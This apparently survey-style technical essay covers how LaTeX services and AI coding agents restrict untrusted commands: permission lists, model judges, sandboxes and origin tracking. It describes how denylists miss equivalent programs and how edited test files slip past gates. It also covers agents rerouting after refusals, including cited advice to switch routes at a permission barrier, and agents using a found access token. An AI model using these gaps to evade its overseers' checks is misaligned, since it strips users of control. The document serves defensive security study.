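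The study seems inconsistent about which defence is harder to set up. It describes command restrictions as more difficult, but also says that a sandbox takes administrators more work at the start. Both claims can be true. Closing shell escape takes one setting, and every legitimate document that doesn't need it still compiles, so the operator gets no sign that file access is still open. Building a sandbox takes longer, but much of the unfinished work is easy to notice, because a compile that can't find its fonts fails immediately.

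The advice seems right for a service that has to offer most of LaTeX's features. But these results give no reason to think strict restrictions are worse for a service that can refuse many of those features, and they don't show how well the restrictions would have worked without whatever other protections were in place.

### What the restrictions cost authors

arXiv still restricts what submissions can do, and its instructions to authors show the price. Shell escape is off "for security reasons", according to arXiv's *Common Mistakes that cause Automated Processing to Fail*. An author whose paper includes coloured source code has to run the colouring program at home and upload the stored result. *TeX Submissions* adds that the author must do this with the same TeX Live version that arXiv uses. TeX Live's own list has permitted a program for this job since 2024, so arXiv apparently doesn't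 rely on that list.

arXiv also refuses to convert figures from one format to another during a compile. It gives security as one reason and accuracy as another, because a faulty conversion could change a figure's scientific meaning. It rejects PDFs that contain JavaScript, citing possible risks to its systems.

arXiv allows only a short list of compilers. *The 00README File Format*, which describes the settings file that goes with each submission, lists plain TeX and LaTeX in a few variants, and any other compiler value makes the submission fail. arXiv added XeLaTeX, which handles Unicode text and modern fonts, in November 2025, but it still doesn't support LuaLaTeX.

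This affects blind readers. In the 2024 mailing-list thread about the file-listing tool, Ulrike Fischer pointed out that arXiv could not process tagged documents, whose PDFs carry the structure that screen readers need. arXiv then allowed no Unicode engines and had no current TeX system. Fischer's group had tagged two randomly chosen arXiv papers, and both needed only minor changes.

arXiv has since dealt with part of this complaint by adding XeLaTeX and a newer TeX Live. But tagging mathematics so that software can read it aloud requires LuaLaTeX, as Overleaf explained in August 2026, and mathematics is much of what arXiv publishes. arXiv makes up for some of the loss by another route. Gerrard (2024), in *TUG 2024 in Prague*, reports on its work to convert most LaTeX submissions into web pages, which are generally easier for blind readers to use than PDFs.

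arXiv's instructions do not say why LuaLaTeX is missing, and security may not be the reason. The security case against it has become somewhat weaker since 2021. From TeX Live 2024, Lua's functions for writing files and changing folders obey the same limits as the rest of TeX, according to Karl Berry's *tl24 pretest*. LuaTeX still needed a fix for a shell-escape bypass in 2025, though. Lacombe and colleagues thought that blocking LuaTeX achieved little by itself, because ordinary LaTeX macros can do most of the same things less conveniently.

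Many authors now use both designs for the same paper, because they write it on Overleaf and submit it to arXiv. Overleaf keeps a checklist for them, since a project that compiles without errors there can still fail on arXiv. This sometimes happens because the two TeX installations are a few months apart, or because the two services compile differently.

### How arXiv compiles papers now

The 2021 result for arXiv describes AutoTeX, which arXiv used for decades but retired for new submissions in April 2025. According to *Legacy Submission System*, AutoTeX tried several TeX programs until one produced a PDF, guessed which files belonged to the paper and added links that the author had not written. It also supplied about 70 extra packages, many of them outdated, although only 0.65% of recent submissions depended on them.

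arXiv's new system runs only the compiler selected for the submission and records the choice in the settings file. arXiv gives transparency and easier maintenance as its reasons, and doesn't mention security. But it is also easier to check what a submission can do with one known compiler than with a program that tries several in turn.

arXiv has also restored a convenience without reopening shell escape. Authors used to have to upload a finished bibliography, because arXiv did not run the programs that make one. Since late 2025 it runs them itself when the finished file is missing. A document that uses the biblatex package can influence which program arXiv runs, but only from a choice of three. The service starts the program, not the document, so the author gets the bibliography without gaining a way to start commands. The program still has to read a stranger's file, and a bug in it could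 matter.

arXiv now seems to use containers too. Gerrard reports that Norbert Preining, who works on arXiv's TeX software, said in a 2024 talk that arXiv was rewriting its submission system to use Python and Docker containers. The programme for TUG (2026), the annual meeting of the TeX Users Group, lists another talk by Preining, on "a dockerized version of TeX Live" for turning arXiv's TeX files into PDFs.

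This does not show that arXiv uses the containers as a sandbox. Containers also let several versions of TeX run side by side, which arXiv needs to rebuild old papers, and a container set up for that purpose may have more access than an untrusted document should get. Neither the report nor the title of the later talk describes what arXiv's containers can access.

arXiv offers TeX Live 2023 and 2025 and plans to follow the annual releases more closely than it used to, so it could soon move to TeX Live 2026, which disabled the limit on reading files. arXiv does not say how it blocks file access, but if it relies on that limit, it will need a replacement when it upgrades. Preining also announced the 2026 release, so arXiv probably knows about the change. One replacement would be a container that holds only the submission and a copy of TeX, so that even a document that could read every file in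 it would have access to almost nothing sensitive.

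## How coding agents check a command before it runs

TeX Live's allowlist has 13 programs, and a few maintainers debate each addition. Coding agents need far more programs, and each project needs different ones, so the companies that make agents leave much of the list to the user. Unlike a LaTeX compile, a coding agent can also stop and ask a person before it runs a command.

Coding agents differ widely in how much they check. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents. The simplest, a research tool of about 100 lines, limited only the agent's spending and number of steps. At the other extreme, Codex combined written rules, a second model that reviews requests, and an operating-system sandbox.

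### One command through the gate

Suppose an agent has changed a JavaScript project, and its model proposes a single line containing two commands to run the tests. The first command moves to a subfolder, and the second runs `npm test`, the usual test command for such projects, inside a helper program that stops it after 30 seconds.

Claude Code's permission check first splits the line where the two commands join, because permission for one command shouldn't extend to whatever follows it. According to Anthropic, each part must then pass the check separately. The first command needs no permission because moving to a subfolder of the workspace counts as a read-only action. For the second, Claude Code removes the timer, one of a fixed set of wrappers it recognises, and compares the rest with the user's rules. A rule can contain a wildcard that stands for any text, so one rule can permit npm test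 with any options.

If the user has a rule that allows the command line, Claude Code runs it immediately. If no rule covers the line, Claude Code shows it to the user, who can allow it once, allow it and have Claude Code remember the answer, or refuse it. Claude Code also asks when it cannot fully parse a line or when the line is longer than 10,000 characters.

Codex compares words instead of text. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a scheme in which each rule lists the words a command must begin with, such as "npm" and then "test". The timer in the example would apparently prevent a match, because its name would come first. Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words and simple connectors. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection to a file, Codex treats all of it as a single request to start a shell. A rule that permits npm test then doesn't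 apply, which is the cautious result. But a rule that forbids one of the commands inside the line presumably doesn't apply either, so the outcome depends on Codex's other settings.

In Codex, unlike in Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also lets it run outside the sandbox, so a mistake in the rule removes both the command check and the sandbox.

After the gate permits a line, the agent usually passes it to a shell, which interprets it again. The shell fills in variables, expands wildcards into file names and finds the program that each name refers to. The gate's decision is therefore reliable only if it interpreted the line as the shell does. Even when the interpretations match, according to Anthropic, a rule that blocks a command or requires approval for it covers only the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

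### Three lists and their editors

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a denylist, an allowlist and an ask list. The ask list covers every command not on the other two and leaves the decision to a person or a second model. In some agents, users can also add a command to the ask list themselves, so that it needs approval even when another rule would allow it.

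A command can match several lists, so the order in which an agent checks them matters. Claude Code checks the denylist first, then the ask list, then the allowlist, and stops at the first match, so a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad prohibition. Codex applies the strictest rule that matches, which gives the same result. Docker's agent checks the allowlist before the ask list, according to its manual, *Permissions*. If a user allowed every command of the version-control program git but wanted to confirm each upload of code to a server, Claude Code would ask before an upload, whereas Docker's agent would run it without asking.

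Users can edit the lists in a settings file or add a permission by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. Claude Code then saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same project. Codex sometimes proposes a rule, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully. Unlike TeX Live's maintainers, a user answering a prompt is in the middle of another task and wants to dismiss it.

A project can also include its own rules, which is risky because the project may come from a stranger. Claude Code ignores a project's permissions until the user confirms that they trust the folder, but it applies the project's prohibitions immediately, since these can only restrict the agent. Administrators can set rules for a whole organisation that no user or project can override.

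Many things people want to forbid can't be expressed as a rule of this kind. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that developers wrote in plain English for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that the agent's built-in controls covered 16.6% of them, and human annotators' labels supported a much lower figure. For example, a permission pattern can't enforce an instruction never to commit secrets, because it doesn't inspect what a file contains.

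### How much attention people pay

Chen and Lin argue that the ask list gives little protection because users approve 93% of requests. That figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample size or time period for it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an approval rate of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine, but points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. That comparison is weak evidence at best, because people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

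To test attention directly, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was altered, and nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

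Developers working on their own machines may well do better, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The result also comes from Anthropic, which published it to justify replacing these prompts with its own product. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have approved so many, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may just have been the fastest clickers. Still, a real user would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to catch even half of such commands.

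Users tired of permission prompts can also stop them permanently by adding rules to the allowlist. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a script interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

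### What denylists miss

If people approve nearly everything, the denylist has to stop the dangerous commands. Chen and Lin tested how well denylists can do this. They collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public GitHub projects that used the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode.

One project's list had six rules, each stopping a different program from displaying files that hold a project's settings and often its passwords. The rules covered the obvious programs, but a standard Linux system has many others that can display a file, including some normally used for something else.

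To measure this, Chen and Lin needed to know what each list was meant to prevent. They assumed that a list was meant to prevent an operation if it blocked at least one command that performs it. They considered the list incomplete for that operation if it failed to block another command on the system that does the same thing. They looked at seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership.

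A language model read the documentation for each program on a standard Debian system and proposed ways the program might perform each operation. Chen and Lin's software then ran every proposal in a sandbox and checked its effect. To test reading, for example, it put a random marker in a file and looked for the marker in the program's output. If a proposal failed, the model had up to five attempts to repair it. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker could afford to do the same.

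For each operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted it missed at least one command with the same effect. Lists for all three agents had this problem. Lists from the most popular projects, those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, were sometimes better, but there were only 11 of them, and their failure rate was still above 44% for every operation.

The true rates are probably higher. The model can't have found every method, and each program had to do the job without help from another. Chen and Lin also left out network operations, such as sending a file to another machine.

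They tested three explanations and consider two confirmed. The first is that list authors don't know the less common programs. For most operations, the less popular a program was among Debian users, the more likely it was to get past a list, though popularity made almost no difference for deletion. The second is that list authors deliberately leave out programs with several uses because the agent needs them for harmless work. Programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one.

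The evidence for the second cause is weaker than it looks, because a program that can do several things has several chances to get past a list and would score higher even if no list author had thought about it. Chen and Lin's argument against the third explanation, that list authors overlook abilities hidden behind a program's main purpose, has a similar weakness. They found that programs got past lists more often when a short guide to their common uses mentioned the operation, but programs whose guides mention an operation are also much more likely to be able to perform it.

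Completing the lists would take a lot of work. A list would need 217 more commands on average to block reading fully, but only three to block changes to a file's permissions. Blocking everything a list already targeted would take 180 additions on average and 603 in the worst case. That average is lower than the one for reading because many lists don't try to block reading. Even then, a list would be complete only for that one system, and installing another package could add a new gap.

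A command missing from the denylist normally goes to the ask list, so a person can still stop it. Chen and Lin show that the lists are incomplete, but their conclusion that the whole gate is weak also depends on users approving commands without reading them. In their threat model, an attacker who controls the agent's commands through prompt injection also knows the denylist, which is realistic because many projects publish it with their code.

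### What this says about allowlists

Chen and Lin did not test allowlists, and their main result doesn't apply to allowlists. A program that whoever wrote the allowlist has never heard of won't be on it, so the agent has to ask for permission or refuse to run the program. Ignorance, the first of the two causes, therefore makes an allowlist inconvenient rather than unsafe. This is the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder saw in starting from no access.

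An allowlist fails closed if the agent refuses unlisted commands. Anthropic says Claude Code does this by default when no user is present, denying any call that needs approval but doesn't have it. If the agent asks the user instead, the protection depends on the user's answer, which was usually yes in Anthropic's experiment.

The second cause affects allowlists more. Developers most want an agent to have programs with several uses, so these programs are likely to be on an allowlist. The allowlist then permits their harmful uses too, as with MetaPost and extractbb on TeX Live's list. A rule that also specifies the arguments can help if the arguments determine what the program will do, but for compilers and test runners they don't.

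### A model as the judge

In a third kind of check, a second language model reads the proposed command and decides whether it may run. The main argument for this is that a rule cannot account for whether the user wanted a particular file deleted. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced such a check as a preview in March 2026, and auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

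Deny rules and narrow permissions still apply alongside the judge. But auto mode sets aside permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the judge. Most file reads, and edits inside the workspace, go ahead without review. The judge reviews all other actions, including most shell commands.

Anthropic gives the judge the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. The explanations therefore can't sway the judge toward approval, and a malicious web page that has misled the agent can't directly mislead the judge as well. However, the judge may be unable to determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel. Anthropic also tried showing the judge only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that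 users had plainly asked for.

Running a model on every action takes time and costs money, so the judge works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks the action, with a bias towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons through the case and can reverse the decision. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

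The second stage also increases the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic tested the judge on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%.

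Unlike a rule, the judge has information about the user's consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

When the judge blocks something, Claude receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block, and can then try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because similar commands tend to get the same verdict. Still, a miss rate per command can understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

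The judge did far better than people in the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked the judge with artificial cases. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. These tests measure different things, and the 17% miss rate on real cases of overreach is probably the best guide to ordinary use, despite the small sample.

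A prompt injection test provides only limited evidence of how well the judge works. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the judge or any permission prompts, so the judge had almost nothing to stop. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate was 19.03% when Codex had full access and 5.83% in its automatic review mode.

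### Rules first, then a model

A gate can also use rules for the clear cases and consult a model only about the others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built one that first rewrites a command into a standard form, removing wrappers and simple disguises. It then gives the command four scores from 0 to 1, for the kind of program, the files it touches, its resemblance to known attacks, and its structure, and combines them:

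risk = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × known attacks + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command with a total score below 0.15 and refuses one at 0.35 or above. It passes commands between these limits to a model, unless one piece of evidence is strong enough to justify refusal by itself. One test command arranged for a script to run when the session ended. It scored 0.6 for the kind of program and zero for everything else, for a total of 0.18, so CARE passed it to the model, which correctly refused it.

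Liu and colleagues tested several gates on 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous.

| Gate | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Model judge alone | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with model judge | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

The text patterns, a small denylist, missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands. CARE's rules did better than the model judge alone and were over 100 times faster. Adding a judge to CARE corrected only three mistakes, which could be due to chance. The judge was a fairly small open model without access to the conversation, so its score is weak evidence of how a stronger model with more information would do.

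Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary use than in this test. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands were dangerous, then in every 10,000 commands CARE would miss 24 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. By the same calculation, the model judge alone would miss 33 dangerous commands and block about 1,100 safe ones. A stricter threshold for CARE's rules raised detection to 96.8% but blocked 23% of safe commands.

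Liu and colleagues also tested CARE on 600 commands that a language model had written in response to harmful requests. With no gate, 74.8% ran successfully in a container. CARE's rules alone reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the model judge raised it to 52.5%. The rules-only version blocks every uncertain command, so adding the judge can only let more commands through.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the commands, but they did not test this with a different judge. Claude Code's judge and agent also come from one family of models, but its judge works with different information, so the result may not apply to Claude Code. CARE's judge receives only a single command and the evidence from the rules, so it cannot take the user's request into account or detect an attack that the agent has spread over several harmless-looking commands.

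## When a permitted command runs code the model wrote

Most command gates, including CARE, check one command at a time. Such a gate can interpret a command correctly and apply the right rule, yet still allow something the rule's author would have refused, when the command runs code that the agent wrote a few steps earlier.

### Editing and testing

For almost any programming task, an agent needs permission to edit the project's files and run its tests. Together, these permissions let the model run any code it can write, because it can put that code in a test file and the test runner will execute it.

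When an agent edits a file inside the workspace and then runs the tests, the gate's rules permit both steps. The edited code then runs with all the privileges of the test process, which without a sandbox are the user's own. A denylist doesn't help, because the code can delete a file through a system call without starting the forbidden deletion program, and that call never passes through the gate.

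A model can run code it wrote even when the test command is fixed in advance. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype that works on a temporary copy of the project. Ark always runs the same test command, but the model can edit the code that the command runs. Ark's file tools reject any path outside the copy, but a test process can open files without using those tools, so something else would have to confine it.

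*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes the side effects of its shell tool as "anything the command does" and adds that the surrounding program does not track which files a command has changed.

### Five steps from a list of 20

If a gate permits 20 commands, an agent can arrange them in 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five steps. A gate that checks each command separately distinguishes only 20 kinds. Real sessions are longer. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) replayed 60 recorded agent sessions containing 1,457 shell commands, or about 24 each. At that length, the number of possible sequences has 32 digits.

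Nearly all of these sequences are harmless or pointless, though the dangerous one above needs only two steps. The arithmetic overstates the danger by including the harmless sequences, but also understates it by counting "edit a file" as one command whatever text goes into the file.

A gate could keep a record of earlier steps. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular projects give to coding agents. Of 1,361 rules in them, 16% depended on the order of events or on where data had come from, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a version of the project. Checking whether an agent has obeyed such a rule requires looking at more than one action. Their system, ActPlane, keeps the necessary history and enforces the rules in the kernel, so it also covers actions inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.

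Remembering earlier actions helps a command checker enforce rules about order, but a rule against editing code and then testing it would block normal programming.

It is undecidable in general whether a set of permission rules can combine to give someone a right they shouldn't have, so no procedure can check every set correctly in advance. Fast checks exist for some simple rule systems, but those systems don't include programs that run arbitrary code.

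### Reading the code before it runs

If the command reveals too little, the gate could also inspect the code, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits what inspection can achieve. If a yes-or-no question about what a program does when it runs has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no checker can answer it correctly for every program.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Suppose one could. Any calculation that touches no files can be given a final instruction to delete one. The new program deletes a file only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

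The theorem is about all programs taken together, so a programmer can still read a ten-line test and be sure that it only adds two numbers. A checker can also be right every time if it is allowed to return "not sure". Some checkers reject any code they cannot show to be safe, which means they also reject some harmless code. Others, like the filters that LaTeX services used, look for known warning signs and miss harmful code that lacks them.

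Both kinds of checker help catch mistakes, though false alarms can waste a reader's time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a small test of four coding agents in which automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code, but the author counted no real bugs of the kind under study. A lenient checker is also vulnerable to an adversary, because the model can rewrite its code until the warning signs are gone.

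If the inputs are known, an operator can find out whether a test will delete a file within 30 seconds by running it for 30 seconds and watching, but needs a sandbox to do this safely.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone else gets it to misuse its powers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. The compiler had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing records.

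The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and could not indicate which it was using. Hardy considered having it check file names. Refusing every name in that folder would have blocked people who had good reason to write there. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would have needed an update for each new sensitive file. The system's rules for opening a file eventually contained 14 logical operators, and each new exception either opened a gap or broke a legitimate program.

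Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Someone without the right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

A test runner is a deputy in much the same position. The gate permits it for testing, but it runs whatever code the author of the tests wrote, with its own permissions. The match is closest when an agent's rules let a permitted command run outside the sandbox. The test runner then has access that the model lacks, and the model can use that access by editing a file. If everything the agent starts stays in one sandbox, the model can get past the gate's rules but gains no access beyond the sandbox.

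The agent is a deputy too, since it acts with its user's authority and a stranger's text can steer it.

### What changes when the attacker is a model

A human contributor who is allowed to edit a project and have its tests run can do the same thing. A model differs from a human contributor mainly in how much it does, how it responds to a refusal and how easily an outsider can redirect it.

Models issue many commands, which adds to approval fatigue. Writing code and then running it with a permitted command can be dangerous, but it looks exactly like ordinary work and may happen dozens of times for good reasons.

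Agents also keep going after a refusal. In one of Li's experiments, a strict gate refused at least one command in 54 runs of harmless tasks. The agents changed their shell command in 38 of those runs, and they finished the task in 36 of the 54. Users generally want this, because many of the refusals were for unsupported syntax and the agents only had to write the command more plainly. But the same habit can undermine a refusal that matters. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces advice that a coding agent wrote to reduce wasted effort, with no attacker involved. The advice was that once the agent has confirmed a permission barrier, it should stop testing it and immediately switch to another route.

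It is less clear how often agents cross a boundary without being steered. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, an agent behind a gate tried to cross in 5 of 90 steps. In all five runs without a rules file, one agent also used an access token it had found in the project. These are small numbers from a few invented boundaries, but they suggest that most agents stay within limits most of the time.

An outsider can change that with text alone. Li planted instructions in a project's introductory file and ran two coding agents on it, each with two models. The agents carried out the instructions in all nine trials with one model and in three of nine with the other. Chhabra and colleagues cite earlier work in which 94.4% of the agents tested were vulnerable to prompt injection. The newest models resist far better, as Anthropic's own tests showed, but the difference between Li's two models means that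 a gate's designer can't assume the model will resist.

### Keeping interpreters and build tools off the list

The most direct defense is to permit only programs that cannot run other code, as TeX Live did when it had to remove the TeX engines from its own list. Li built a gate called ShellPlan on this principle. It accepts a limited part of the shell's language, interprets each line once and starts the programs itself, so no shell can interpret the line differently. It specifies the acceptable arguments for each of 20 common utilities and refers all interpreters for approval.

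Li proved limits on which processes permitted commands can start and which files they can write, assuming that the utilities behave as specified. The proof excludes test runners and npm because they execute project code. When Li allowed a test runner in a replay of real sessions, ShellPlan admitted 398 steps, 44 of which broke the policy. All 44 were test runs.

In an experiment with ten models and nobody to approve exceptions, attacks succeeded in none of 90 runs with ShellPlan, compared with 62 of 90 without a gate. With ShellPlan, the agents completed 74 of 100 runs of harmless tasks, down from 93 without a gate. Most of the drop came from the four smaller models, which went from 33 to 18 of 40, while the six strongest went from 60 to 56 of 60. Four of the ten harmless tasks asked for syntax the gate doesn't support, so these figures reflect the strictness of the whole gate more than the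 effect of losing access to interpreters.

The main drawback of blocking test commands is that the agent cannot find out whether its changes work. The user could approve each test run, but they would have to do so almost as often as the agent changes the code, and they would see only the test command, not what the tests now contain.

### Offering a smaller language

An agent's code needs far more commands than MathTran's formulas did, but a language can still deny code certain powers by default. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, in which the agent writes in the programming language Scala 3 and a compiler checks the code before it runs. The code's types record which capabilities each part retains, such as writing files or using the network. TACIT can therefore require a function that handles secret data to have none, so the function can process the data but can't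 print, save or send it.

This is a cautious checker of the kind Rice's theorem allows. It uses the programmer's annotations to check each part of the program separately, which takes far less computation than tracing every possible flow through the whole program. The agent can still use recursion and define its own functions.

TACIT's limitation is that existing projects are written in languages its compiler does not check. An agent asked to repair a Python project, for example, has to write Python and run Python tests. If TACIT let the agent start the project's test runner, its guarantee would not cover what that process did. The approach is better suited to new code that an agent writes to connect a few well-defined tools than to general software development.

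### Tracking origins and granting powers per action

A third reply is to limit what untrusted text can influence. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this by dividing the agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for meeting notes to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. A privileged model receives the request and the list of available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. A malicious instruction in the notes can therefore spoil the summary but cannot add a step to the program.

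It might still affect the data, for instance by changing an address that the program later uses. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks these records before every tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests built around office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance.

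The protection fails if an agent treats data as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The first two agents handled it as untrusted data, but the second included it in a request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending data between agents through a separate channel. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel.

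A coding agent does something similar whenever it saves text to a file and then executes the file. Zheng and colleagues point out that systems that track information at the level of tool calls don't observe what a tool does once it starts. CaMeL's fixed plan is probably also a poor fit for debugging, because the next edit depends on an error message that nobody has seen yet. Its plans use a subset of Python in which the model cannot define functions.

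Progent keeps the ordinary agent loop and restricts each tool call instead. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model turn the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. Progent blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when

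A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that every call P′ allows was already allowed. A logic solver makes this comparison, and a proposal that adds any call needs approval. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo did. Attack success there fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the experiment approved every proposed expansion.

AgentDojo suits this method because a payment call's name and arguments describe almost everything the payment will do, whereas a test command describes very little of what will run. "Run the tests" is a single member of A(P) whatever the test files contain, so an agent can change what the command does by editing those files, without changing the policy. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not cover attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, and fixing a bug normally requires permission to both edit files and run tests.

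Progent has other drawbacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assessed an earlier version, notes that its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. Progent's default refusal message also prompts the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish legitimate tasks, but it also encourages the agent to look for another way to do what was blocked, and a gate has to withstand that search.

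In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) extend the tracking of origins to programs that the shell starts. They consider a command's effects impossible to predict reliably, so their system runs each command in a sandbox, records which files the command and its child processes open, and sends network traffic through a proxy. A file written under the influence of untrusted text keeps an "untrusted" label, and a test that later opens the file gets the same label. FLOWSH checks the command's file changes before applying them and its network requests before sending them.

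The label addresses the edit-and-test problem because it follows the code from the edit to the test. Compared with a sandbox that requested approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe, FLOWSH reduced approval requests from 6.7 to 1.2 per completed office task and from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed terminal task. Its task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower, and it took 17–34% longer. The comparison assumed that a person answered every approval request correctly.

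FLOWSH's standard policy has an exception that lets a command send confidential data out if everything that influenced the command came from trusted sources. The policy would therefore not stop a model with aims of its own from sending out such data when no untrusted text is involved. An operator can remove the exception, but Kim and colleagues expect this to require more approvals, and they did not test the policy without it.

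### Accepting any code and confining it

The remaining option is to assume that the agent can run any code and limit what that code can reach. Kim and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this approach when nobody is available to approve anything. Their lax sandbox allowed every operation. The standard one protected critical configuration files and limited the network to commonly used sites. The strict one made the file system read-only and allowed connections only to package repositories. In the attack tests, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once planted text had reached it, so the results do not depend on how well the model resists such text.

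| Defence | Office tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 51 of 51 | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 3 of 39 | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 | 2.2% |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 0 of 40 | 61.8% |

The strict sandbox stopped every attack but was nearly useless for terminal work because the agent couldn't write files. The standard sandbox kept most of the lax sandbox's usefulness and stopped 36 of 39 attack attempts. The three that succeeded all used the same attack, which wrote a configuration file in the project. FLOWSH stopped that attack as well and scored within three points of the standard sandbox on terminal tasks, but it completed many fewer office tasks.

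The three sandboxes produced different results because they left different files and sites accessible. Someone has to choose which files and sites to allow before the agent starts.

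## How a sandbox confines an agent's commands

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs instead of checking the command that started it, so the same limits apply to code the model just wrote and code the user has relied on for years.

### One test run inside the boundary

When the agent that edits a JavaScript project runs `npm test`, this time with Claude Code's sandbox turned on, Claude Code first converts the user's settings into a set of limits and then starts the shell inside them. According to Anthropic, the defaults let a command write to the workspace and a temporary folder and read almost the whole disk. The list of sites it may contact starts empty.

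In a sandbox, each process inherits the limits of the one that started it. When the shell starts npm, npm starts the test runner, and the test runner executes the file that the model has just edited, the same limits apply to all three processes. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system launches a Codex command with reduced permissions, which every descendant process inherits.

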